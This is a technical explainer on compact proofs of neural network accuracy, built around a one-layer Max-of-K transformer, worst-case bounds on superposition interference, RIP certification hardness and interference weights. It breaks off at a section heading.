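# Worst-case norm bounds and case analysis for superposition interference in proofs about neural networks

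## Compact proofs and the small transformer they were tested on

A compact proof is a short, checkable argument that a particular trained neural network reaches at least a stated accuracy. People usually estimate accuracy by running the network on a sample of inputs, which can miss rare failures. Running it on every possible input would give the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows so quickly with their length that this is feasible only for very small problems. A compact proof also covers every input but takes far less computation to check. The accuracy it guarantees is lower than the network's true accuracy, sometimes so much lower that the guarantee is worthless.

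The saving has to come from knowing something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, took that knowledge from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. By their account, most earlier verification work reasoned from a network's architecture alone and proved local facts, such as that a slight change to one input doesn't change the output. They wanted to prove a global statement about one specific set of weights. Their main difficulty was the parts of the network they could not explain. An explanation of a network is almost never complete, and a proof has to bound the effect on the output of whatever the explanation omits.

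### The proof template

Every theorem in the paper gives a lower bound *b* on the model's average score over some distribution of inputs. In the experiments, the score is accuracy and all inputs are equally likely.

The proof has two parts. *C* is a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number. *Q* is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no greater than the true accuracy of the model with those weights. Running *C* on the model *M* gives the bound *b* = *C*(*M*), and the proof consists of *Q* and a record of that run. Because *Q* holds for all weights, the theorem is still true if the researchers have misunderstood the network, but the bound will be weak.

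Gross said in AXRP's podcast episode *40* (2025) that the group wrote *C* as ordinary PyTorch code and argued *Q* with pen and paper, though a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical arguments step by step) could handle both. A gap remains because *Q* concerns real numbers, while *C* runs on rounded floating-point numbers. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close it and leave that to later work.

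The length of a proof is the computation needed to check it. *Q* is short even compared with the list of the model's weights, so running *C* accounts for nearly all of the length. The paper reports the length both as a count of floating-point operations and as the rate at which it grows with the size of the vocabulary, the input or the model. The length excludes the work of finding the proof. Researchers may study a network for months, or run a long computation to decompose one of its matrices, but only the work of confirming that the result is right counts toward the length.

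Tightness is the certified bound divided by the true accuracy. If a model is right on 99.92 percent of inputs and a proof certifies an accuracy of at least 50 percent, the tightness is about 0.5.

Two extreme proofs show the trade-off between length and tightness. In the empty proof, *C* returns zero without looking at the weights. The theorem holds because accuracy can't be below zero, but the bound is vacuous, meaning valid but too weak to be useful. In the brute-force proof, *C* runs the model on every input and returns the fraction it gets right. The bound then has a tightness of exactly 1, but the proof is enormously long. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), slides from a talk on the project, implements this version of *C* in five lines of Python and leaves *Q* as an exercise.

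A proof can also run the model on half the inputs and count the other half as failures, which gives a valid lower bound of roughly half the true accuracy for half the computation. Varying the fraction of inputs takes no insight and produces a straight line of proofs between the two extremes. To count as compact, a proof must give a bound well above that line for the same amount of computation.

Interpretability researchers commonly test an explanation by ablation, which means overwriting everything the explanation doesn't cover, with zeros for example, and checking whether the model still performs well. A proof in effect performs what Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. It replaces the unexplained part of the model with whichever values would hurt performance most, out of those the proof has not ruled out. If the model still gives the right answer, it also does so with the real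 values, because they are among the possibilities. Ordinary ablation is a much weaker test, since zeros are seldom the worst case.

### Why anyone wants such proofs

The older motive is assurance, since a random sample does little to rule out a small, hard-to-find set of inputs on which a model behaves very badly. Proofs of this type divide the inputs into groups and bound the worst behaviour in each. A user can therefore keep the same proof strategy while changing how much each group counts or checking whether any bad input exists, though Gross warned in the AXRP interview that the bounds may then be much worse.

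The other motive, which Gross said gradually displaced the first, is to grade explanations. Interpretability has no agreed test of whether an explanation is good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations that each looked valid. With compact proofs, researchers can choose between such explanations by turning each into a proof and comparing the proofs' lengths and the tightness of their bounds. A shorter proof corresponds to a simpler explanation, and a tighter bound to a more accurate one. The two teams were studying group operations, a family of problems from algebra, and the method has had some success on that task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a follow-up study by Wu and colleagues showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter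 bound at the same proof length.

This kind of grade is also hard to cheat. Gross compared it with causal scrubbing, which randomises whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the behaviour survives. The entire network passes that test as an explanation of itself, but as a compact proof it is just brute force, as its length shows. This matters if AI systems will be producing explanations in bulk, because an automated search will exploit any weakness in the measure it optimises.

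A loose bound does not by itself show that an explanation is bad. Gross said that existing interpretability work scores horribly when judged strictly by this standard, and he attributed this partly to proofs requiring something most of that work never aimed to provide. A proof has to show that the irrelevant parts of a network are irrelevant even in the worst case, which can be very hard even when the explanation of the relevant parts is excellent. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the project, welcomes the finding that shorter proofs explain better but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. *Interactions between crosscoder features* supports this pessimism so far, since its bounds are informative for a single layer of a small language model but vacuous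 for the whole model.

### The Max-of-K model

Gross and colleagues picked about the simplest transformer they could, because formal reasoning takes a lot of work and they first wanted to know whether anything could beat brute force. A transformer is the type of network behind modern language models. The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of *K* given numbers. In the main experiments, *K* is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. Each number is a token in a 64-item vocabulary, and the order of the tokens, such as 41 being larger than 40, is not built into the model. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and four tokens was the longest input for which the group could feasibly run the brute-force proof. Each further token multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

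The model has one layer with a single attention head and none of the other blocks that larger transformers contain. It represents each token as a vector of 32 numbers, called an embedding, and adds a second vector for the token's position. It has 8,320 weights. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 percent of all possible inputs. Accuracy over all possible inputs averaged 0.9992 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0015.

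The model's output is a list of 64 scores called logits, one per token, and its answer is the token with the highest. With *x* for the input tokens, *x*_q for the last of them (the query token), *E* and *P* for the token and position embeddings, *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O* for the attention head's matrices and *U* for the matrix that turns vectors into logits, the whole computation is

logits = softmax[(*x*_q*E* + *P*_q) *QK*ᵀ (*xE* + *P*)ᵀ / √32] · (*xE* + *P*) *VOU* + (*x*_q*E* + *P*_q) *U*

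(This *Q* is a weight matrix, unrelated to the argument *Q* above.) The expression inside the softmax is the QK circuit. It gives each of the four positions a score, and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The factor (*xE* + *P*) *VOU* is the OV circuit, which determines what each attended token contributes to the logits. The last term is the direct path, through which the query token affects the logits without passing through attention.

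Multiplying out the matrices and separating the effect of a token's value from the effect of its position produces five tables of numbers. The right-hand column gives averages over the 151 models.

| Table | Size | What it holds | What the trained models look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE | 64 × 64 | Attention score for each pair of query token and attended token | Score rises by 1.236 for each step up in the attended token |
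| EQKP | 64 × 4 | Change in that score due to position | Typical entry 0.31 |
| EVOU | 64 × 64 | What an attended token adds to each logit | A token's own logit gets 21.68 more than the average other one |
| PVOU | 4 × 64 | What an attended position adds to each logit | Negligible |
| EU | 64 × 64 | What the query token adds directly | Typical entry 2.54 |

The model has learned to attend to large tokens and copy whatever gets the attention. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a rise of 1.236 in the score multiplies the attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 50, 48, 20, at the average slope, 50 gets about 92 percent of the attention and 48 gets nearly all the rest. Copying then puts the logit for 50 ahead of the logit for 48 by roughly (0.92 − 0.08) × 21.68, or about 18, and entries of 2 or 3 from the direct path are too small to reverse that order.

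To check this reading, Gross and colleagues took a singular value decomposition of EQKE, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. The first pattern had strength around 7,800 and the second 13. The first pattern hardly depends on the query token and increases steadily with the attended token, as the algorithm requires. The researchers also set EQKP to zero, which moved average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993. Copying fails for the smallest tokens, up to about 6, whose own logits are not the largest in their rows of EVOU. That matters only when all four tokens are that small, which happens in about 0.01 percent of sequences.

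### Noise terms, superposition and interference

A noise term is the part of a model's computation that is left after subtracting the explained part. In EQKE, it is what remains after removing the dominant pattern. This remainder is small and looks close to random, and Gross's impression is that the model performs better without it, but a proof must still account for it because it is not zero. EQKP, PVOU and EU are also noise terms, since the explanation "attend to large tokens and copy them" does not cover them. The problem gets worse when several matrices are multiplied together. Each may have a tiny remainder, and a proof that avoids multiplying the matrices out to save compute has to allow for the remainders combining in the most damaging way. For EQKE, the resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error.

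One familiar source of such remainders is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French", and in the standard picture each feature has its own direction in the space of the network's internal vectors. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. With 33 features in 32 dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that reading out one feature also picks up a share of any overlapping feature that is active on the same input. If two directions of length one have an inner product of 0.1 (the usual measure of overlap, zero for perpendicular directions), and the second feature is active at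 strength 3, the readout of the first is off by 0.3. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) counts any nonzero inner product as interference and regards positive ones as the harmful kind. Shi and colleagues use the term superposition only if, in addition to the overlap, a single decoder can recover each feature to within some tolerance.

The Max-of-K model partly fits this description. It has 64 token embeddings in 32 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. To copy tokens perfectly, the OV circuit's matrix, EVOU, would need equal entries down the diagonal and, apart from a constant added to each row, zeros everywhere else. Such a matrix has rank at least 63 (rank is the number of linearly independent rows), but EVOU passes through a 32-dimensional bottleneck, so its rank is at most 32. Some unwanted contribution from one token to another token's logit is therefore unavoidable.

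The same reasoning does not apply to the attention scores. Ranking tokens by size takes only one pattern, which fits easily in 32 dimensions, so the dimension count does not force EQKE to have a remainder. Information that the model keeps in the embeddings for copying may leak into the attention scores, which would fairly count as interference. Or the remainder may persist only because training put no pressure on the model to remove it. Gross and colleagues call it "structureless" and do not attribute it to superposition.

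In the AXRP interview, Gross treated two kinds of noise as separate problems. Extra training might suppress noise that does nothing anywhere in the network. Noise from other circuits that do useful work cannot simply go to zero, and he thought handling it would take some systematic arrangement of the directions that lets a proof limit their overlap with little computation. This harder problem looks like interference between features, and it is presumably what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean when they name "superposition noise" in much larger models as an unsolved obstacle for compact proofs. Interference is thus one source of noise terms, but it is unknown how much of the noise in Max-of-K it accounts for.

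### One bound for all inputs, or one for each case

A proof can limit a noise term in two ways, regardless of where the noise comes from. One is to use a matrix norm (a single measure of a matrix's size) or the largest entry in a table to calculate a single limit that the noise never exceeds on any input. The other is to divide the inputs into groups and calculate a separate limit for each. The single limit takes little computation, but the proof must then compare the worst noise found anywhere with the narrowest lead found anywhere, even if no input has both.

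Idealised arithmetic with the averages above shows how much this can matter. Suppose the noise can shift the difference between two logits by up to 5, about what two direct-path entries of opposite sign would do. In the sequence 49, 49, 50, 49, the three copies of the runner-up take almost half of the attention, and 50 leads by only about 1.5. A proof that compares 5 with the smallest lead on any input therefore certifies nothing. A proof can instead split the sequences by whether they contain the number just below their maximum. It counts the 6.1 percent that do as failures. In all the others the lead is at least about 12, even with three copies of the runner-up, so the proof certifies an accuracy of about 94 percent with the same limit on the noise.

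Splitting can also tighten the bound on the noise. The direct path depends only on the query token, so a proof that handles each query token separately can bound one row of EU at a time, using a smaller bound for rows that vary little. But each split lengthens the proof, and splitting until every input is in its own group is brute force.

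## How far superposed features can interfere with one readout

Interference between features is the easiest noise term to calculate because it requires only a set of directions, with no attention or logits. Suppose each of *n* features has a unit vector *w*_i in a *d*-dimensional space, where *n* is larger than *d*. Only a few features are active on any one input. The network's internal vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength *x*_j, a number between −1 and 1.

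### The interference sum

To read feature *i*, a later layer takes the inner product of the internal vector with *w*_i. Since *w*_i has length one, the result is

readout of *i* = *x*_i + Σ *x*_j ⟨*w*_i, *w*_j⟩,

where the sum runs over the other active features. That sum is the interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, allow the direction that reads a feature to differ from the direction that represents it. What matters then is the overlap between one feature's reading direction and the other features' representing directions. They even construct examples in which the representing directions are nearly parallel and every feature still reads out accurately. The bounds below also work in that setting, but they are easier to follow with one direction per feature.

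The amount of interference a readout can tolerate depends on how the next layer uses it. Suppose each feature is either off (0) or fully on (1), and the next layer treats anything above 0.5 as on. The readout is correct as long as the interference stays below 0.5 in size. Larger positive interference can make an off feature look on, and larger negative interference can make an on feature look off. More generally, some threshold works if the largest error on an off feature is smaller than the weakest active strength minus the largest error on an on feature (Vompa, 2026, *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*).

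Our example has 10,000 features pointing in random directions in 1,000 dimensions, with *k* = 10 other features active. No published paper works through this example, and the figures come from rough arithmetic, accurate to about two digits.

Two random directions in *d* = 1,000 dimensions have an inner product of typical size 1/√*d*, or 0.032, and either sign is equally likely. The sum of *k* = 10 such terms is typically about √(*k*/*d*) = 0.1, because the terms partly cancel. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same order of magnitude for the interference in a unit-length probe. On an ordinary input, the interference is therefore about a fifth of what the readout can tolerate, but a proof that has to cover every input can't rely on this typical size.

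### Four bounds on the sum

The Gram matrix *G* is the *n* × *n* table of all the inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so subtracting the identity matrix *I* leaves only the overlaps between different features. The interference on all the readouts is (*G* − *I*)*x*, and the interference on feature *i* is row *i* of *G* − *I* times *x*. Feature *i*'s own strength drops out because the diagonal of *G* − *I* is zero. With ten other features active at strength at most 1, the rest of *x* has length at most √10, or about 3.16.

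**Operator norm.** The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. One entry of a vector can't exceed the vector's length, so the interference is at most ‖*G* − *I*‖ × √*k*. For random directions the largest eigenvalue of *G* is about (1 + √(*n*/*d*))² = 17.3, so the operator norm of *G* − *I* is about 16.3 and the bound is about 52, a hundred times the threshold. The bound is this large because it counts the interference on all 10,000 readouts against a single one, and because it assumes an input along the direction that *G* − *I* stretches most, which in general mixes thousands of features. No arrangement of the directions can bring the bound below 9 × 3.16, or about 28, because the eigenvalues of *G* add up to *n* and at most *d* of them are nonzero, so the largest is at least *n*/*d* = 10.

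**Row norm.** An inner product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the interference on feature *i* is at most the length of row *i* times √*k*. The row has 9,999 entries of typical size 0.032, so its length is about 3.16 and the bound is about 10. Considering one readout at a time has lowered the bound by a factor of five. Most of what remains is still slack, because the bound is exact only for an input proportional to the whole row, with nearly every feature active at once. Rearranging the directions also lowers this bound only slightly, because some row must have length at least 3, which gives 9.5.

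**Coherence.** The coherence *μ* of a set of directions is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. The interference has at most *k* terms, none larger than *μ*, so it is at most *kμ*. Garg and colleagues use this argument in their proof. In the example, the largest inner product among the 50 million pairs is about 0.18, so the bound is 1.8. Of the three bounds so far, only this one uses sparsity by counting each active feature separately.

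Interference with readout *i* is greatest when the *k* active features are those with the largest absolute values in row *i* and each feature's strength has the same sign as its entry. The sum of those absolute values is the exact maximum. In a typical row, the ten largest absolute values run from about 0.13 down to 0.105 and add up to about 1.1. If strengths cannot be negative, only entries of one sign can combine, and the sum falls slightly but still rounds to 1.1.

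| Quantity | Formula | Value | Multiplications to cover all readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator norm bound | ‖*G* − *I*‖ × √*k* | 52 | on the order of *nd*² = 10¹⁰ |
| Row norm bound | length of row *i* × √*k* | 10 | on the order of *nd*² = 10¹⁰ |
| Coherence bound | *kμ* | 1.8 | on the order of *n*²*d* = 10¹¹ |
| Exact worst case | sum of the *k* largest absolute entries in row *i* | 1.1 | on the order of *n*²*d* = 10¹¹ |
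| Typical interference | √(*k*/*d*) | 0.1 | |
| Reading threshold | | 0.5 | |

The last column shows how much computation the tighter bounds require. A proof can compute the operator norm and all the row lengths from a *d* × *d* matrix, without writing out the *n* × *n* table. Coherence and the exact worst case need every pairwise inner product. Here that takes ten times as much computation, and the ratio, *n*/*d*, grows as more features share the same space.

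Using the largest entry in each row of the table, instead of the largest in the whole table, tightens the coherence bound with little extra computation. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a single large inner product makes the whole set look bad when measured by coherence. If one pair in the example overlapped by 0.9, the coherence bound would rise from 1.8 to 9 for every readout, while the exact worst case would change noticeably only for the two features in that pair, to about 1.9. The row-by-row bound would limit the increase to those two features. For a typical row of the original example, it gives about 1.3, which is close to the exact worst case.

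Researchers in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements, call the exact worst case over all rows the cumulative coherence, or Babel function. *Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit With Noise Stabilization* (2015) notes that it never exceeds *k* times the coherence.

### What a better arrangement could do

Random directions are far from the best arrangement for the coherence bound. *Explicit restricted isometries* (Kümmerle and Mixon, 2026) gives the Welch bound, by which the coherence of *n* unit vectors in *d* dimensions is at least √((*n* − *d*)/(*d*(*n* − 1))). For the example, this minimum is 0.03, so the bound allows *kμ* to be as low as 0.3, safely under the threshold.

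For a prime *p*, Kümmerle and Mixon describe a family of up to *p*² vectors, built from quadratic polynomials, with *p* complex entries each. No inner product between two different vectors exceeds 1/√*p* in magnitude. Taking *p* = 499 and writing each complex entry as two real ones gives 249,001 directions in 998 dimensions with coherence at most 0.045. Ten other active features can then interfere by at most 0.45, so every readout is correct on every such input. The short number-theoretic proof needs none of the 10¹¹ multiplications. Random directions would need more than 12,000 dimensions for comparable coherence, which exceeds the number of features.

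This is an extreme instance of the systematic arrangement that Gross hoped might let a proof bound overlaps with little computation. Nothing suggests that training produces anything so orderly. But the example shows that superposition alone doesn't rule out worst-case guarantees, even with far more features than dimensions.

Garg and colleagues prove that if linear readouts of *n* features are to be accurate to a fixed tolerance on every input with at most *k* active features, the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*), which is almost quadratic in *k*. Random directions need on the order of *k*² log *n* dimensions, so other choices of directions can improve the growth rate only slightly. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to the readout does not help much. A nonlinear decoder can recover the features from about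 *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions, but it no longer reads each feature with a single inner product.

### Loose bounds and rare bad inputs

If only three other features are active instead of ten, the coherence bound for random directions is 0.53. This is just over the threshold, so a proof that uses the bound certifies nothing. The exact worst case for a typical readout is about 0.36, so no input with three other active features can cause a misreading there. The proof fails only because the coherence bound is too loose, and sorting the row to find the exact worst case fixes it.

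With ten other features active, the exact worst-case interference is 1.1. Sorting the row identifies a set of ten features that would push the readout well past the threshold. The readout is therefore not always correct, and no finer proof can show that it is. It may still be correct on nearly all inputs, but proving that requires counting the bad inputs or weighting them by how often they occur.

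These two failures look the same because both produce a bound above 0.5. They need different remedies, and it is easy to use a lot of computation on the wrong one. In the example, tightening the bound from 52 to 1.1, a factor of almost fifty, still certifies almost no readouts.

The bad inputs seem to be very rare. An interference of 0.5 is five times the typical size, and if the sum behaves like a Gaussian variable, about one active set in three million turns a given off feature on. Turning this estimate into a guarantee requires tail bounds. Vompa shows that, for an active set fixed in advance, about *k* log *n* dimensions are enough to read every feature accurately with high probability, compared with *k*² log *n* for a guarantee over all active sets. But this probability is over random feature directions as well as random strengths. A trained network has one fixed set of directions, so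 the theorem doesn't guarantee accurate readouts for it.

The number of dimensions needed also depends on how errors are counted. Li and colleagues studied a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of features from a superposed vector, again with random directions. With a fixed threshold, and with *k* growing more slowly than any power of *n*, they found that about 8*k* log *n* dimensions make all the outputs correct with probability approaching 1. Driving the expected number of wrong outputs to zero takes twice as many, because the AND outputs share features and one unlucky draw can make many of them wrong at once. A proof that adds up the errors of separate outputs will therefore give a weaker result than one that counts the inputs on which at least one output is wrong.

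Whether a bad input is rare or impossible depends on facts about the inputs that can't be determined from the feature directions alone. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder (a tool that learns a dictionary of feature directions from a network's activations) that picks features one after another. Its dictionary can include closely aligned features as long as they are not active on the same input. If two such features never occur together, the sorted-row calculation includes a case that can't happen, and the bound is loose after all. But a proof can exclude that case only by showing that the features never occur together, which is a claim about whatever computes them.

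We can find the worst case for one readout by sorting the features by their contributions, but only because the interference is a plain sum, in which each feature contributes the same amount whatever else is active. Checking every active set separately would be impractical. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten features out of 9,999, and a computer that checked a billion billion sets per second would need almost 90 million years. Sorting is no longer enough once correctness depends on several readouts together, or once features interact inside the neurons of an MLP layer.

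### Certifying all small sets at once

One might hope to certify a property that every small set of features shares, instead of using a single operator norm for everything or checking 10³³ cases separately. Compressed sensing researchers have studied one such property, the restricted isometry property (RIP), for two decades. A set of directions has the RIP at sparsity *s* with tolerance *δ* if, for every *x* with at most *s* nonzero entries, the squared length of the internal vector is between (1 − *δ*) and (1 + *δ*) times the squared length of *x*. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the property as approximately preserving the length of sparse vectors.

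The difference between the two squared lengths is the sum, over the active features, of each feature's strength times the interference on it. Equivalently, RIP bounds the operator norm of *G* − *I* on every set of *s* features separately. This removes the main source of looseness in the operator norm bound, which allowed all 10,000 features to be active. If RIP holds at sparsity *k* + 1, then *k* other features can interfere with any one readout by at most *δ*√*k*.

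Random directions have this property with high probability for *s* up to roughly *d*/log *n*, but checking whether a particular matrix has it is hard. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) proves that deciding whether RIP holds for a given matrix, sparsity and *δ* between 0 and 1 is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every case unless P = NP. The proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether some *K* columns of an integer matrix are linearly dependent, which was already known to be NP-hard. If such columns exist, some nonzero sparse vector maps to zero and RIP fails for every *δ* below 1. Otherwise, every sparse vector keeps at least a minute fraction of its length, and RIP holds for a *δ* extremely close to 1.

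Compact proofs might seem to escape this, because their length excludes the work of finding them. In the worst case they do not. In this reduction, RIP holds exactly when there are no *K* dependent columns. If every matrix with the property had a short, quickly checkable proof of it, then every "no" answer to an NP-hard problem would have one too, which complexity theorists widely believe to be false. (This consequence follows from the reduction, though Bandeira and colleagues state their result only for algorithms.)

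The theorem has two limits. First, its *δ* is so close to 1 that the property guarantees little more than that no sparse combination vanishes, whereas applications need something like *δ* below 0.4. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (2014), by Natarajan and Wu, partly closes that gap by showing that even approximate certification is hard if a conjecture about small-set expansion in graphs is true. Second, worst-case hardness does not mean that every matrix is hard to certify. Bandeira and colleagues note that RIP may be easy to verify for particular matrices, for instance from their coherence when the sparsity is small. Natarajan and Wu left open whether the problem stays hard for matrices with good coherence.

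*The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) estimates how the time needed to certify RIP grows for random matrices. The certifier must never approve a matrix that lacks RIP, and must approve nearly all matrices with independent Gaussian entries. When *s* is below about √(*d*/log *n*), with a factor depending on *δ*, checking the size of the largest entry of *G* − *I* does this in polynomial time. For *s* well above √*d* and up to about *d*/log *n*, the paper gives evidence that the time must be at least about *n* raised to the power *s*²/*d*, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. An existing algorithm takes about this long by exhaustively checking only sets of about *s*²/*d* features and scaling the result up to sets of size *s*.

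For *n* = 10,000, *d* = 1,000 and *s* = 100, the formula gives very roughly 10⁴⁰ steps, which is too many to run but far fewer than checking all 10²⁴² sets would take. With ten other active features, *s* = 11, which is below √*d*, so the result doesn't apply. The worked example fails because its worst-case interference is too large, and that worst case is easy to find.

Only part of this lower bound is a theorem. Ding and colleagues prove that ordinary random matrices have RIP, that random matrices that map a hidden sparse vector almost to zero do not, and that no polynomial in the matrix entries of degree much below *s*²/*d* can reliably tell the two kinds apart. Extending the bound from polynomials to all algorithms depends on the low-degree conjecture, which is that no fast algorithm solves natural problems of this type when low-degree polynomials fail. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025)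 have since refuted the general version of this conjecture for longer running times, in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, and Mao (2026) refuted the standard general version, for polynomial time, in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*.

How much this weakens the RIP result is a matter of judgement. Both counterexamples to the Boolean conjecture rely on hidden algebraic structure from error-correcting codes, and neither gives a faster way to certify RIP. Ding and colleagues had acknowledged that the formal conjecture did not quite cover their matrices. Buhai and colleagues still allow that the failure of low-degree polynomials may count as evidence of hardness. The theorem about polynomials still holds, but the inference from it to hardness deserves less confidence than it did in 2020. *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016), by Wang, Berthet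 and Plan, provides separate support. According to Ding and colleagues, it rules out polynomial-time certifiers beyond roughly √*d* under an assumption about detecting dense subgraphs, but only when *δ* shrinks to zero.

Trained feature directions are not independent Gaussian vectors, and their structure can make certification much easier, so none of this shows that trained networks are hard to certify. Kümmerle and Mixon showed that methods using only the absolute values of the inner products can reach sparsity up to a limit of *d*^(2/3), rather than around √*d* as many researchers believed until recently. They also constructed matrices that come arbitrarily close to this limit in the exponent. They handle the few large inner products separately, by showing that no small set of features contains many of them, and use simple row sums for the rest.

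The average-case result bounds only the time needed to produce a certificate from the matrix alone, so there may still be a proof that takes very long to find but little time to check. Moreover, a network may not need RIP, which covers every combination of features, including those that never occur. The network can read its features well on real inputs even if it falls far short of satisfying RIP.

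### Interference weights

The same overlaps appear when researchers describe how one layer's features affect the next layer's. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that if both layers hold their features in superposition, the connections between features are superposed as well. Multiplying out the matrices gives a weight from every feature in one layer to every feature in the other. Many of these weights serve no useful function and exist only because the directions overlap, and Olah, Turner and Conerly call them interference weights.

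In its simplest toy model, the network is trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The matrix of feature-to-feature weights is *WᵀW*, the Gram matrix again, except that training sets the lengths of the directions. Olah and colleagues measured how much the loss changed when they removed each weight, and they trained a second copy from a different random seed. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

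Simply discarding small weights fails when useful weights and interference weights overlap in size. They overlap in a second toy model, which has 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated function to compute. The same overlap had already appeared in a real one-layer language model, in a feature that responds to base64 text (a way of encoding data as letters and digits).

Olah and colleagues suggest that whether researchers can safely leave out interference weights may be "the pivotal question" for any attempt to explain a network as a whole. To explain a network's behaviour on one input, a researcher has to deal only with the features active on that input, but an explanation meant to hold on all inputs has to deal with every weight. If most of those weights are noise with no pattern to describe, the explanation never gets much shorter than the network. Olah and colleagues think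 it likely that alignment research can set interference weights aside, or at least that these weights matter much less than the useful ones. They are not fully convinced, and they ask readers to treat all the note's claims as preliminary.

A proof has to allow for interference weights, as it does for any other noise term. The note mentions a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. A worst-case bound has to cover these inputs.

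The other obstacle is the number of weights, which is the square of the number of features. Separating useful from interfering weights by either of the note's principled definitions requires handling all of them. Anthropic was already training feature dictionaries with tens of millions of entries, and the note raises the concern that billions will eventually be needed, which would mean at least 10¹⁸ weights. A row norm bound doesn't require listing the weights, but it grows with √(*n*/*d*). For a billion features in 10,000 dimensions, with ten others active, the bound is about 1,000, compared with a reading threshold of 0.5.

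## Bounding a transformer's noise terms with matrix norms

The interference sum depended only on directions and their inner products. In a transformer, a noise term is usually a product of several weight matrices, and a short proof may have to bound that product without computing it. Gross and colleagues worked through this problem for the attention scores of the Max-of-K model. The figures below come from the one model they examined most closely, unless described as averages.

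The table EQKE contains the scores, with a row for each query token. It is the product of four matrices: the query-side embeddings, *Q*, *K*ᵀ and the key-side embeddings. Its largest singular value, about 7,440, corresponds to the pattern the researchers understand, and the next largest is just under 15.

Softmax depends only on differences between scores in the same row, because adding a constant to a whole row does not change the attention weights. A proof therefore needs to bound the row difference of the noise, which is the largest gap between two entries in the same row. Suppose the understood part of the scores puts token 50 ahead of token 48 by 14. If the row difference of the noise is below 14, then token 50 still gets more attention than token 48, whatever the query token is.

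The average slope of 1.236 per token applies after the model has divided the scores by √32. In the units of the table, the slope is 1.236 × √32, or about 7 per token. Noise with a row difference of 7 can therefore cancel the advantage of a token over the one just below it.

### Doing without the full table

With a vocabulary of *v* = 64 and *d* = 32 dimensions, computing EQKE takes on the order of *v*²*d*, or 131,072, multiplications. A proof that never forms a 64 × 64 product can take about *vd*², or 65,536, and one that reads each matrix only once takes about *vd*, or 2,048. Avoiding the 64 × 64 product only halves the count because the vocabulary is only twice the number of dimensions. For a language model with 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, the three figures would be about 10¹³, 8 × 10¹¹ and 2 × 10⁸.

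Even 10¹³ multiplications is feasible, and Gross agreed in the AXRP interview that multiplying the matrices out "isn't that bad", including in large networks. But when a nonlinear step sits between the matrices, there is no single product to compute, and going through all the ways the nonlinear steps could act amounts to running the model on every input. The researchers used the attention scores of Max-of-K as a practice case, skipping the multiplication to find out whether they could control the error without it.

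### Peeling off the low-rank parts

A singular value decomposition of EQKE gives two directions in embedding space, one shared by nearly all queries and one that encodes a token's size. Gross and colleagues split the query-side embeddings into a part along the query direction and a remainder, and split the key-side embeddings the same way along the size direction. The product of the parts along these directions is a rank-one matrix, which takes little computation to evaluate exactly.

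Subtracting any single pattern (a rank-one matrix) from EQKE leaves a remainder whose operator norm is at least the second singular value, 15, which is too large. The researchers therefore also removed the strongest remaining pattern from each of the two embedding remainders, and the strongest pattern from *Q* and from *K*.

Each embedding matrix is now a sum of three pieces, and *Q* and *K* are sums of two, so expanding the product gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. In 35 of them, at least one factor has rank one, so the whole term has rank at most one. Each of these terms is therefore a single column times a single row, which takes about *v*² multiplications to write out. The last term, the product of the four leftovers, is the noise term, and the proof has to bound it without multiplying it out.

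The true row difference of this noise term is 1.85, about a quarter of a token, and the average over all 151 models is 1.99. The term's largest entry is just over 1 in absolute value, so doubling it would give a nearly tight bound of about 2. But both the row difference and the largest entry are computed from the full table.

The entries of the four leftover matrices are close to normally distributed, and their singular values show no notable structure. Their product has slightly more structure. Its largest entries occur where the query and the attended token are both large, and its row difference is somewhat bigger than that of random matrices with the same spread. Gross and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this. When the maximum is large, the gap between it and the next-largest token is usually wider, so errors there do less harm and training does less to remove them.

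### Bounds from singular values

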